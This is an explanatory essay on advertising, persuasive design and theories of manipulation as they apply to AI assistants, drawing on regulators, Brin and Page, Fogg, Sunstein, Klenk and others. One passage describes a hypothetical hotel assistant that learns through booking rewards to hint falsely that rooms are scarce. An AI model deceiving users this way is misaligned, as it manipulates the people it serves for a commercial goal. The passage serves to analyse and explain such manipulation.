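# Manipulative Persuasive Design and Deceptive Advertising in AI Assistants

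## The basic terms of advertising, persuasive design and AI assistants

Advertising is the paid promotion of a product, a service or an idea. It has long helped to pay for newspapers and broadcasting, and it now pays for most free web services, such as search engines and social networks. Companies have recently begun to bring it to AI assistants, which are products such as ChatGPT that answer questions and do tasks in conversation. The AI search company Perplexity tried adverts in 2024, and Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have since followed or announced tests (Schneier on Security, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, 2026). People go to an assistant largely for advice, and they want to know whose interest that advice serves. To see why this is hard to tell, a reader needs a few terms from advertising and product design, and a rough picture of how an assistant puts an answer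 together.

### What an advert is and who pays for it

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, has a definition of an advert that is also useful outside the law. In the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an advert is information that promotes somebody's message, for commercial or other ends, and that a platform shows in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information". A charity's paid appeal is therefore an advert, and so is honest journalism that somebody later pays to spread. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive trade practices, gives an example in its guide for businesses. A lifestyle magazine reviews family cars and ranks one hybrid first, without taking money from the carmaker, so the review is not an advert. The carmaker then pays for a link to the review on another magazine's site. That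 link is advertising, even though the article has not changed.

Defining advertising by payment can leave out a shop's assistant that recommends the shop's own brand. No outside sponsor pays for the recommendation, so on a plain reading it is not an advert, but the shop has much the same reason to skew the advice as a shop paid by a sponsor. The broader term "commercial influence" means any change in what an AI system recommends that is due to someone's commercial interest. It covers both sponsored and own-brand recommendations.

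A service funded by advertising has two groups of customers. Users get the service free or below cost, and advertisers pay to reach them. Benjamin Day ran The New York Sun this way in the 1830s, selling the paper for less than it cost to produce and making up the difference with adverts, according to the legal scholar Tim Wu's history of the business, which Lopatto summarises in *Tim Wu on advertising, Donald Trump, and Google's central tragedy*. Online platforms do the same, according to the *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020) by the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. They offer the core service free, build up a critical mass of users, and then earn money from businesses on the other side of the platform. The CMA put UK spending on digital adverts at £14 billion, or about £500 per household, and noted that households bear this cost through the prices of the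 goods they buy. Facebook's annual revenue per user rose from less than £5 in 2011 to more than £50 in 2019.

Whether the user is a customer is disputed. Wu (2019), in *Blind Spot*, calls companies that attract attention and resell it "attention brokers". Newman (2026), in *Attention Capitalism*, objects that a broker is a matchmaker who brings together two parties that both want to do business. On Newman's account, the user barters attention for the service, the firm sorts that attention by what it knows about each person, much as a refinery separates crude oil, and the advertiser consumes the result. The user is then closer to a worker or a supplier than to a buyer. Some of this disagreement is about metaphors, and Wu and Newman agree that the money comes from selling users' attention. Newman puts the share of revenue from this source at about 90% for Meta and 75% for Google. Such a firm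 cannot ignore its users, because if they leave it has nothing to sell. But it has a conflict of interest when the best answer for the user is not the best one for the company or its sponsor, and it then has an obvious incentive to favor the side that pays.

### Attention, trust and native advertising

Attention is worth buying because it is scarce. Newman borrows a distinction from psychology between attention that a person directs towards a goal and attention that something outside the person catches. Someone looking for a new restaurant uses the first kind to read down a page of search results, and the second when a banner at the side catches their eye. People with too much to take in also search less and rely more on quick judgements and preselected options. In one field study that Newman cites, car buyers whom the researchers had worn down with a vast number of options spent over a thousand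 dollars more than the others. Replication attempts have cast doubt on part of the psychology behind this, "ego depletion", which is the idea that willpower runs down with use. Newman thinks the effect survives them, and the claim that attention is scarce hardly depends on it.

Advertisers also pay for trust. The FTC's guide explains that readers who know an article is an advert may not open it, and will weigh its contents differently. An advertiser therefore benefits when its message carries the standing of the publication or service around it. Native advertising, which is paid content made to look like the unpaid content around it, relies on this benefit. RTDNA's *Guidelines for Native Advertising*, written for broadcast journalists, attribute both the format's extra value and its ethical problem to this resemblance, and add that native adverts can bring in far more money than banners.

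In a well-known newspaper example from June 2014, Netflix hired The New York Times's recently established advertising studio to promote the second season of *Orange Is the New Black*, its series set in a women's prison. The studio interviewed women about their time in prison and produced "Women Inmates: Why the Male Model Doesn't Work", a 1,500-word article with video, audio and illustrations. Burrell's *How The New York Times has turned 'paid for' content* reports that the piece carried a "paid post" notice and a statement that the newsroom had no part in it. Digiday (2014) collected praise from journalists, including a tweet from David Carr, the paper's own media critic, who opposed journalistic compromise. Steve Rubel of the public relations firm Edelman told Digiday that the advert worked because it drew readers into a larger subject instead of telling them to watch a show.

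Native adverts vary in how informative they are and whether they are openly labelled. In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a cabinet company pays a lifestyle magazine for an article called "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen". The article is laid out like every other article on the site, and most of its pictures promote the company's cabinets. Without a clear notice, readers would take it for the magazine's independent opinion, so they would be misled about its source even if every claim about the cabinets were true.

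### Brin and Page's warning

An honest publisher can label the kitchen article because it is a separate item, but advertising money can also affect the parts of a service that no advertiser has paid for. Google's founders gave an early warning about this. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes the prototype they built as doctoral students at Stanford. In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by adverts would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

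In their own system, for example, a search for "cellular phone" returned a study of how phone calls distract drivers near the top of the results. The study ranked there because it scored highly on their measure of a page's importance, which was based on the links pointing to the page. They thought a search engine that sold adverts to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

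The appendix describes several ways the bias could work. The crudest is to sell the ranking itself. A search engine, OpenText, was reported to be doing this, and Brin and Page considered it more insidious than ordinary advertising because searchers could not tell which sites had paid for their place. The news caused an uproar, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. A subtler method would be to slightly raise the scores of "friendly" companies and lower those of competitors, which would be very hard to detect but could still affect a market. A search engine that sells adverts may also be tempted to leave its unpaid results poor. Brin and Page had noticed that one major engine did not return a large airline's homepage when people searched for the airline's name, and that the airline had bought an expensive advert tied to that search, which it would not have needed with a better engine.

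This is thin evidence. The airline story concerns one company on one engine, and Brin and Page did not show that anyone had left out the homepage on purpose. They also granted that some advertising would survive even on a perfect engine, since sellers will always have something new to promote or a rival's customers to win over. Their reasoning about detection has lasted. Users punished OpenText because they found out what it was doing, but they do not punish a small adjustment that even experts cannot find, and Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate it. As a remedy, they proposed a competitive search engine that would be transparent and based in a university. Google did not follow that model, and by the time of the CMA's study it had more than 90% of the UK search advertising market.

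### Persuasive design

Adverts influence people through messages, but a product can also influence them through the way it works. The standard starting point for studying this is the research of B. J. Fogg, a psychologist at Stanford. Fogg (1998), in *Persuasive Computers*, defined a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change people's attitudes or behaviour. The definition requires intent. A rainstorm makes people buy umbrellas, but it does not persuade them, because no one intends that effect. In Fogg's view, machines have no intentions either, so a computer counts as persuasive only through the intentions of the people who designed it, the people who gave it to someone, or the user who adopted it to change their own habits. A dieter who buys a calorie counter is an example of such a user.

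Persuasive design means designing a product to change what its users do or believe. The term is neutral. Many of Fogg's early examples were about health, such as a heart-rate monitor that sounds an alarm when an exerciser leaves the chosen range. Fogg also listed less wholesome examples in a table of who gains and who loses. One was a slot machine whose animation and narration make gambling more compelling, so the casino gains and the player loses money and time. Another was an installer that seems to require users to register but doesn't. Designers would now call the installer a dark pattern, a design choice that steers people into decisions they would not otherwise make, usually to the provider's benefit.

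Fogg's later book *Persuasive Technology* defines persuasion more narrowly, excluding coercion and deception, so a banner advert with a fake warning that the computer is running out of resources does not count. That is a sensible definition of "persuasion", but "persuasive design" needs a wider meaning, because the same design skills can be used to persuade, coerce or deceive, and it is often unclear which a real product is doing. Fogg taught these skills to many people who went on to work at Facebook and Google or to found start-ups (MIT Technology Review, 2010). Newman's examples from social media include notifications that arrive at irregular intervals, which strengthen the craving to check, and feeds that scroll endlessly.

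In the 1998 paper, Fogg argued that computers persuade as tools, as media that let people experience something, and as "social actors". People respond to a computer socially, Fogg wrote, when it has lifelike features, plays a role such as coach or assistant, or follows social rules such as greeting, apologising and taking turns. Fogg's example was a children's CD-ROM called "5-A-Day Adventures", in which a character named HB praised children for eating fruit and vegetables. Its web address belonged to Dole, a company that sells fruit and vegetables. Fogg counted it among the technologies from which everyone gains, and perhaps everyone did, but the friendly character also had a sponsor. Today's AI assistants routinely greet, apologise and take turns, and can do so on any subject the user brings up.

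### How an assistant produces an answer

The core of an AI assistant is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train to produce text. They first train it on an enormous quantity of writing until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers so that it can hold a conversation and follow instructions. The model retains something closer to a set of tendencies than a database. For example, if the training text often praised a certain hotel chain, the model is more likely to mention that chain.

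Suppose someone asks an assistant for a quiet hotel in Lisbon for under €150 a night. The assistant's software puts this question into a longer text and sends the whole text to the model.

The text usually opens with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product. The operator may or may not have made the model. The instructions cover things like the tone of the answers, the subjects to avoid and the tools available, and the user does not normally see them. A travel company's system prompt might include an instruction to mention its loyalty scheme. The earlier turns of the conversation and, in some products, stored notes about the user come after the system prompt.

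The model's training has a cut-off date and its recall of detail is unreliable, so many assistants add retrieval. Software searches the web or a private collection, selects some pages and copies passages from them into the text the model reads. For the Lisbon question, the pages might be a newspaper's travel article, the hotels' own sites, and a list of "best hotels" whose publisher earns a commission on bookings. The model can use this material for the length of the conversation, but its training does not change. An assistant with retrieval often contains a search engine, and any bias in the engine's ranking carries over into the answer.

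Tools work in a similar way. A tool is a program, such as a hotel price service, a map, a calendar or a payment system, that the model can call by writing a request in a fixed format. The software runs the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An AI agent is an assistant that uses tools to search, compare or buy on the user's behalf. An agent may repeat this process many times before the user sees anything, and the first thing the user sees may be a confirmed booking.

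The model uses all this as input to write the answer. The app then lays out the screen, which may include material the model did not produce. The screen may show links to sources, product cards, buttons and, in some products, a labelled advert that a separate system has picked to suit the conversation.

### A page of results and a single answer

A search page lists paid and unpaid results as separate items, with labels on the paid ones, and a user who distrusts the first result can move on to another. A security expert and a data scientist complain in their essay on Schneier on Security that paid placements on Google are at times indistinguishable from the ordinary results. Still, a paid result can be labeled because it is separate from the others.

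An assistant answers in continuous prose in one voice, so a sentence that names a hotel reads the same whether it draws on the training, the system prompt, a retrieved page, a price service or all of them together. The Schneier on Security essay illustrates the difficulty by asking whether an assistant recommended an airline or hotel chain for a holiday because it suits the traveller best or because the company pays for every mention. The traveller can also ask follow-up questions and get replies tailored to each doubt, which the essay compares to talking with a textbook's author instead of reading the book.

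Simon, in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*, places the ways an assistant can carry adverts on a scale from "obvious" to "hidden". At the obvious end is a labelled box separate from the answer, much as search pages separate adverts from results. OpenAI chose this design for its first test in ChatGPT. Further along are sponsored links among the cited sources, with a small label that users may not notice. At the hidden end, a user asks for the best coffee and the assistant names a brand because the brand has paid. Simon thinks this case is fairly unlikely, since many countries prohibit hidden advertising and the backlash could be severe if it were discovered.

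That reasoning assumes that somebody would discover it. Brin and Page could spot the missing airline because they knew which page should have come first. A request for a quiet hotel seldom has one right answer, and the same assistant may well name a different hotel if the user rewords the question or asks again. A traveller who gets a different name from a second assistant has learned very little about why the first one came up.

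## What separates persuasion from deception and manipulation

Suppose the traveller later learns that the Lisbon hotel pays the company behind the assistant for recommendations. The hotel was quiet, it cost less than €150 a night, and every sentence in the answer was true. The traveller may still complain of manipulation, and whether the complaint is fair depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have proposed definitions since at least the 1970s without settling on one. They agree much more about related kinds of influence.

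### Persuasion, coercion and deception

Rational persuasion means changing people's minds by giving them reasons that they can examine and reject. A hotel, for example, can point to its thick windows or offer a discount, since an incentive is also a reason. In everyday use, persuasion also includes open appeals to emotion, such as a photograph of the view, as long as people can recognise the appeal and weigh it.

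Coercion limits people's options. A mugger with a gun leaves the victim only one acceptable choice, handing over the wallet. The victim's judgement is still sound, and the mugger relies on that. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses this point to distinguish coercion from manipulation.

Deception means causing a false belief, whether through a lie, a misleading impression or an omission. Most philosophers add that the deceiver must intend the false belief, although much of consumer law does not require proof of intent.

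Manipulation overlaps with deception but doesn't require false statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who does not want a friend to board a plane talks about real plane crashes that happened recently. One could still call this deception, because the friend may come away with a false idea of the danger. Other cases involve no statements at all. Robert Noggle's philosophy paper *Manipulative Actions* (1996) retells a story about B. F. Skinner, a psychologist famous for training animals with rewards. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

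Four ordinary cases show where the definitions of manipulation part company:

- A hotel site shows a clock beside the price, counting down from ten minutes. When it reaches zero it starts again, and the price stays the same.
- A charity's fundraiser tells people at their front doors that children will go hungry tonight while this street eats well, and openly asks for £20.
- An advert for a heart check warns that people who skip it triple their risk of dying from heart disease. This is true: the risk goes from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000.
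- An airline's checkout page offers travel insurance with the box already ticked. The box is in plain view and anyone can untick it.

### Hidden influence

The most influential definition of manipulation in writing about technology treats covertness as essential. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions.

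The argument for this starts from autonomy, people's capacity to run their lives by reasons they accept as their own. People can discount or resist an attempt to influence them only if they know about it. Otherwise, they lose some control over the decision while believing they made it alone. Persuasion and coercion both happen in the open and leave autonomy intact.

AI researchers still use this idea. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective the user cannot see. The paid hotel recommendation fits this definition because the traveller knows that the assistant is recommending something but not why.

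The countdown clock also fits the definition, because buyers do not know that the site invented the deadline. The heart advert is less clear. Readers see the words "triple their risk", but few will know how small the risk was to begin with, or that the advertiser chose the wording to frighten them. Critics can object that hardly anyone could explain the psychology behind any advert, so nearly all influence would count as hidden. Defenders of the definition answer that people use rough but reliable assumptions. Smokers who see a diseased lung on a cigarette packet understand that the health authorities want to put them off smoking. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had paid for the pictures to turn smokers into drinkers.

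The fundraiser is a harder case, because the person at the door knows exactly what is going on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) points out that people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, even though they are hard to miss. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she may see what he is doing.

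Defenders reply that Janice's father did not manipulate her. Either the guilt left her no acceptable choice, which makes it coercion, or she could have refused and gave in to a bad reason. They would say the same about the donor, and about an airline customer who notices the ticked box and leaves it ticked. They have said it about Uber, which queued drivers' next rides before they had decided whether to keep working. They argue that drivers may have felt pressured, but not tricked. This position is consistent, but "coercion" is a strong word for a £20 donation, and the position excludes many cases that most people would call manipulation.

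Klenk also objects that if only successful hidden influence counts as manipulation, the site doesn't manipulate a buyer who sees through the clock, even though it treats that buyer like every other visitor. Klenk worries that governments would then find it easier to educate the public than to act against the manipulators. One reply is that "manipulate", like "deceive", describes only acts that succeed, and that a failed attempt can still be a manipulative practice. This reply seems good enough for the clock, but it doesn't address Janice's case.

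### Trickery and mistakes

Noggle's 1996 theory doesn't require manipulation to be hidden. On this theory, beliefs, desires and emotions can each meet or fall short of a standard. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make another person fall short of one of these standards, and deception is the kind of manipulation that targets beliefs.

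This works very well for the heart advert, where the reader believes something true but feels fear out of proportion to two extra deaths in 100,000. It also applies easily to the clock, which makes the reader believe something false and hurry for no reason.

Deciding whether the fundraiser is manipulative requires a standard for how much guilt is appropriate. Noggle originally used the manipulator's own standard. By that standard, a fundraiser who sincerely thinks that comfortable people should feel guilty is not manipulating anyone, while a cynical colleague with the same script is. Janice's father isn't manipulating her either, because in Barnhill's story he thinks that she ought to feel very guilty. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which avoids the odd result but requires them to explain how guilty someone with £20 to spare ought to feel.

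Customers who overlook the ticked box have their attention in the wrong place, as the theory requires, but those who see it, mean to untick it and never get round to it have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle's newer version, from 2025, is meant to cover this sort of pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, which can include weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement. On this theory, nagging is manipulative when it gets people to give in while thinking that they shouldn't.

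In a 2025 book, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen questions whether pressure works that way, and his doubt seems reasonable. Someone who pays £20 to end an awkward conversation on the doorstep may have made a sensible trade. If so, they made no mistake, and on Noggle's account nobody manipulated them.

### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage" its targets' ability to think a choice through. Manipulation therefore comes in degrees, from subliminal advertising at one end to a road sign warning of deer, which is not manipulative at all. The definition draws on the common picture in psychology of two ways of thinking, one quick and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Manipulators often target the first to bypass the second.

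The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from being too broad. Without it, a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator, as would the makers of a graphic film against texting while driving. Sunstein admits that the word is vague and thinks it should be.

The heart statistic comes from an example of Sunstein's in which public officials issue the warning. He classes their warning as mild manipulation, possibly justified if it saves enough lives. A company that sells heart checks has a weaker justification. Sunstein thinks the ethical objection is stronger when manipulators serve themselves and when they bypass people's judgement, and the company may well be doing both with its advert.

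Two reasonable people could accept the definition and still disagree about the ticked box, because the definition does not settle how much reflection is sufficient for a €12 insurance policy. The box looks like an easy case because it works on people who do nothing. But an essay in The New Republic on Sunstein's ideas notes that defaults exploit procrastination while leaving every option open, so nobody can complain of having had no choice. For serious decisions, such as organ donation, the essay suggests dropping the default and making people choose.

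Guilt is awkward in a different way, because it can come with a good reason. In one of Sunstein's opening cases, a father presses his adult child to visit him in a remote town in Nebraska. He mentions the years he spent raising the child and adds that he may not live much longer. Both points are relevant to whether the child should go. The hungry children in the fundraiser's appeal are also a reason to give, so a guilt trip may engage people's reflection while also putting pressure on it.

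Klenk objects that Sunstein needs a theory of proper influence before anything can count as manipulation, so the definition already assumes a moral judgment. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) later revises Sunstein's definition to influence that does not "respect" its victim's capacity for reflective choice. This avoids the awkward question of quantity, but "respect" needs just as much interpreting. That may not bother Sunstein, whose 2025 work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes a legal right against manipulation and argues that an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

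### Indifference to reasons

Klenk focuses on why the influencer chose the method. Manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they do not care whether their method shows that person a reason for it. They would have used the method even if it had shown none. Klenk first called this carelessness and later renamed it indifference. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that "carelessness" misled readers by suggesting laziness, when the typical trickster plans with great care.

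The clock, the heart advert and the ticked box are all manipulative if their designers chose them only because they sell. Whether the fundraiser is manipulative depends on why the charity chose the script. Talking about hungry children because their hunger is the reason to give is not manipulation, however bad people feel on the doorstep. But if the charity tried twenty scripts and kept the one that raised the most money, it is manipulating people, even if that script happens to be informative.

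This definition sorts the cases better than the others do, but it counts a great many things as manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents manipulate small children, that well-meaning designers of defaults manipulate the public, and that coercion may also be a form of manipulation. Klenk doesn't use the word as a criticism, and treats whether a particular manipulation is wrong as a separate question. Most adverts with music would then be manipulative, and calling them so would tell us little about whether they are objectionable. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because it depends on the designer's reasons, which users rarely see.

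In a 2025 book, Cohen describes manipulation as a cluster of features rather than defining it by strict conditions. These features include exploiting a weakness, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects, and the metaphor of operating a person like a machine links them. Cases range from clear to marginal, with no sharp line between them.

The most useful definition of manipulation for judging adverts and assistants is probably influence that works by hiding itself or by exploiting a weakness in how someone decides. The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed a similar definition in 1978. The clock and the heart advert fit the first part of the definition. The ticked box fits the second, as does fundraising that preys on people who find it hard to say no. Why one word should cover both kinds of influence remains unexplained, though this matters more to philosophers than to shoppers.

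### Whether manipulation has to harm anyone

People often describe manipulation as getting others to act "against their interests", and Barnhill's definition includes a version of this. Sunstein objects that a salesman can manipulate people into buying a car that they go on to enjoy. Similarly, the countdown clock could hurry a traveller into booking the best room in Lisbon, and the site would still have tricked them even though they ended up better off.

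The phrase "against their interests" conflates two kinds of harm. Harm to welfare is a loss of money, time, health or something else that makes life go well. Harm to autonomy is damage to people's ability to decide for reasons of their own. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, a reply to critics, Sunstein recommends separating the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. A definition that includes "against their interests" already contains an answer to the second question, though it is presented as an answer to only the first.

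The welfare argument against manipulation goes back to John Stuart Mill's view that people usually know their own interests best. A seller who manipulates buyers instead of giving them good reasons may well be serving interests other than the buyer's, so a general rule against manipulation protects buyers. Sunstein calls this a rule of thumb that usually works but sometimes fails, for instance when a well-informed friend manipulates a smoker who desperately wants to quit.

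Susser and colleagues grant that online manipulation can cost people money, but they think the harm to autonomy is deeper. The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a ban on manipulation would rule out much of courtship. A possible answer is that false information makes it harder for people to reach the goals they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy of some kind. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues in the same journal, argues that whether manipulative technology actually reduces people's autonomy is a matter for experiments. That is a fair objection to sweeping claims about the internet as a whole, but it has less force when applied to a single purchase that the buyer would have refused if they had known the facts.

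Philosophers were still disputing in 2025 whether manipulation is wrong, and why. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's own reasoning for the manipulators' ends, and that this is wrong even when the end is the other person's happiness, because the manipulator imposed it. Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because it leads people into mistakes, but this may not explain why people feel violated when they find out they were manipulated. Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad, since small manipulations ease social life. But Cohen's definition is broad enough to include calming someone's insecurities at a party, so some of this disagreement is about which cases count as manipulation.

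The two harms also need different evidence. To show a loss of welfare, one compares what buyers got with what they would otherwise have got. To show a harm to autonomy, one has to find out what they knew when they chose, and whether they would object once they learned the rest. The traveller with the paid hotel has lost no money and can complain only of the second harm. (Whether ordinary, open advertising also damages autonomy is a long-running argument of its own.)

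### Manipulation without a manipulator

For Susser and colleagues, and for Sunstein, manipulation requires someone who intends to manipulate. When a travel company writes a system prompt telling its assistant to push partner hotels, that intention belongs to the company. Fogg similarly attributed a computer's persuasion to the people who designed or distributed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case, in which a program tests many versions of a page and keeps whichever sells most. The resulting page could have a frightening headline and a pre-ticked box that nobody chose.

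One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep it and conclude that no manipulation took place, which will not satisfy a user who faces the same screen either way. Between these positions, some philosophers speak of manipulation "in a looser sense", and others blame designers for taking too little care. Marcia Baron makes a similar argument about recklessness, saying that a person can manipulate others by wanting a result and not caring how they get it. In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk requires only that the influence be non-accidental, a condition that recommender systems and generative AI can meet.

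Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four things designers can look for: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when a behaviour raises the reward, or score, that the system receives in training. To find one, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's action, through a change in the user, to the reward.

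Suppose developers train a hotel assistant further and reward it whenever a conversation ends in a booking. Some of its answers happen to hint that rooms are running out. The hint makes users anxious, and anxious users book more often, so those answers score higher. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and after enough rounds the assistant routinely hints at scarcity, whether or not rooms are scarce.

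Nobody asked for the hint, and the model need not have anything like a wish to deceive. But training produced the hint because of its effect on users, much as a salesman hints because of the effect he wants. An incentive in training may therefore take the place of an intention. Identifying that incentive helps developers understand why the behaviour arose, where to expect more of it, and what to change.

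Incentives are an imperfect substitute for intent. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little training. It may also manipulate without an incentive, by imitating manipulative people in its training text. They therefore use a separate notion of intent for systems that reliably act on their incentives. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses it to distinguish a systematic pattern from a fluke. One possible test is to change the situation so that the behaviour no longer serves the objective, and see whether the system adapts. More formal definitions compare an action with its alternatives using the system's own picture of the world,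 but nobody can simply read that picture off a language model.

Incentives and intent are not enough to make an influence manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises also has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and must do so to be useful. Covertness and harm are supposed to distinguish this tutor from the hotel assistant, but both are hard to measure. Users may know that software is choosing for them without knowing how it chooses or what its training rewarded, and Carroll and colleagues see no general rule for which kind of ignorance matters. Asking people whether a system influenced them can itself lead them to say yes. Measuring harm requires comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared without the influence, which is difficult because people also change their minds for other reasons.

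Carroll and colleagues argue that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, even when a system develops a behaviour on its own and even as systems become harder to predict.

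## When open advertising is fair to the person it addresses

People who walk past a poster for orange squash know that somebody paid for it, and why. Every claim on it may be true. Critics have still objected to such adverts because they can make people want squash when they didn't before. If that objection is sound, labelling the adverts in an AI assistant will not be enough to make them fair.

### The argument from created desires

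The best-known version comes from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's *The Dependence Effect* (1958), a chapter of *The Affluent Society*. The chapter attacks the assumption that more production always makes people better off. Economists justified producing more goods by the wants those goods satisfy, but Galbraith thought a want could justify production only if it began with the person who has it, as hunger does. In a rich society, producers create many of the wants they satisfy, directly through advertising and indirectly when people see what their neighbours have bought. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots. It would be kind to find him the shirts, but if he had bred the demons himself, he might be better off reducing their number.

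Galbraith was writing about economic welfare. Applied to autonomy, the argument goes like this:

1. People run their own lives only when they act on desires that are their own.
2. A desire that somebody else created for profit is not one's own.
3. Adverts, including open ones, create such desires.
4. Open adverts therefore violate the autonomy of the people who act on them.

The free-market economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reply in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He argued that people learn from others to want nearly everything except food, shelter and sex. Nobody wanted novels before somebody wrote them, and schools deliberately give children a taste for literature. If learned desires were unimportant, literature would be unimportant too. The same reply defeats the second premise as it stands, because a love of Jane Austen can be a reader's own even if a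 teacher or a publisher instilled it.

Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought none could, because every producer competes with other producers and with the example of other consumers. A traveller alone with one assistant sees fewer competing messages than a shopper in a street full of posters, though Hayek expected other people's example to offset even a single seller's pressure.

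In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), the philosopher Robert Arrington borrowed a criterion from Harry Frankfurt: a desire is one's own, whatever caused it, if one is content to have it. Kleptomaniacs who want to be rid of the urge to steal don't meet this criterion, but a man who wants to look young again after seeing an advert for hair dye meets it if he is happy to have that desire. Arrington thought that most desires from advertising were like the man's, and his evidence was that he often bought the same products again without regret. This is weak evidence, because smokers who want to quit also keep buying cigarettes.

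Arrington also denied that advertisers control their customers. He defined control as deliberately ensuring that every condition for a person's action is in place, and argued that advertisers instead rely on desires for youth or adventure that people already have. He admitted that an advert can occasionally produce a compulsion, as when someone buys a sports car knowing that their family will go short of food.

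Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, answered Arrington point by point. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation* (2020), retells one reply, in which an evil genius uses mind control to make someone dance a jig. The genius is clearly controlling the dancer, even if the trick relies on a desire the dancer already had. Crisp's main point is that people also care how they come by their desires. Many strongly wish not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, so a man who is happy to want hair dye may still have a complaint about the advert. Crisp adds that choosing involves weighing reasons, and that nobody can weigh an association they don't know they have.

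Crisp later gave the example of aftershave in *A World without Advertising?* (2012), a post on the Practical Ethics blog. Smell and price are reasons to choose an aftershave, but an association with excitement, built up by adverts that show the bottle alongside a surfer, is not. Buyers would not accept the association as a reason if they noticed its influence. This replaces the second premise with a narrower one, that a desire is not one's own if it came from a process that one did not notice and would reject. Hayek's reply does not count against the narrower premise, because readers can usually see how they came to like Austen and don't mind.

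The third premise then depends on how many adverts work this way. Crisp thinks a vast number do. A commenter on the blog replied that almost all adverts also tell people something useful, if only that the product exists. The most famous evidence does not support Crisp's view. Aylsworth notes that nobody has replicated the large rise in refreshment sales reported at a New Jersey cinema after it flashed hidden adverts during films, and that the researcher has been accused of falsifying the data.

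Another commenter asked about televised charity appeals, which also use music and pictures to move people. Crisp answered that viewers may be more aware that the programme will play on their emotions, and that giving for the wrong reasons is better than not giving. The first point would also excuse many commercial adverts.

### What adverts do for buyers

Economists also disagree about how advertising affects buyers. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) distinguishes three views. On the persuasive view, adverts change people's tastes and attach them to brands, which lets firms charge more. On the informative view, people learn about products and prices from adverts, which reduces the time they spend searching and makes firms compete. On the third view, adverts add something to the product itself, such as prestige. Bagwell concludes from decades of studies that no single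 view holds in every setting.

An advert may be informative even if it contains no facts about the product. The economist Phillip Nelson, whose argument Arrington summarises, pointed out that heavy advertising pays only if the product is good enough for people to buy it again. Suppose a restaurant spends €20 on advertising for each new customer and makes €10 on each meal. If the food is bad and nobody returns, the restaurant loses €10 per customer. If the food is good and each customer eats there five times, it makes €30 per customer. Only the good restaurant can afford to keep advertising, so its advertising is a sign of quality.

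Sahni and Nair (2020), in *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?*, tested this on a restaurant search platform with about 200,000 users in 13 Asian cities. They showed some users adverts for local restaurants and randomly varied whether the adverts were labelled as paid. The label raised calls to the restaurants by 77%. Its effect was larger when people searched away from their usual city and when a restaurant had few ratings. The restaurants that advertised during the experiment had higher ratings two years later.

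This is good evidence that people can treat payment as a recommendation and benefit from doing so. But it comes from a platform that also showed reviews, and Nelson's reasoning is weaker for things people buy only once. Bagwell cites the economist Braithwaite's 1928 warning that buyers can judge quality poorly and may stay with an inferior product. Crisp rejected Nelson's argument altogether. A good dinner makes the diner better off, but it doesn't show that they chose the restaurant for reasons of their own.

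### Three tests of fair persuasion

Neither side in these disputes has shown that open adverts are all fair or all unfair, so each advert needs to be judged individually. Three tests for doing this are in common use.

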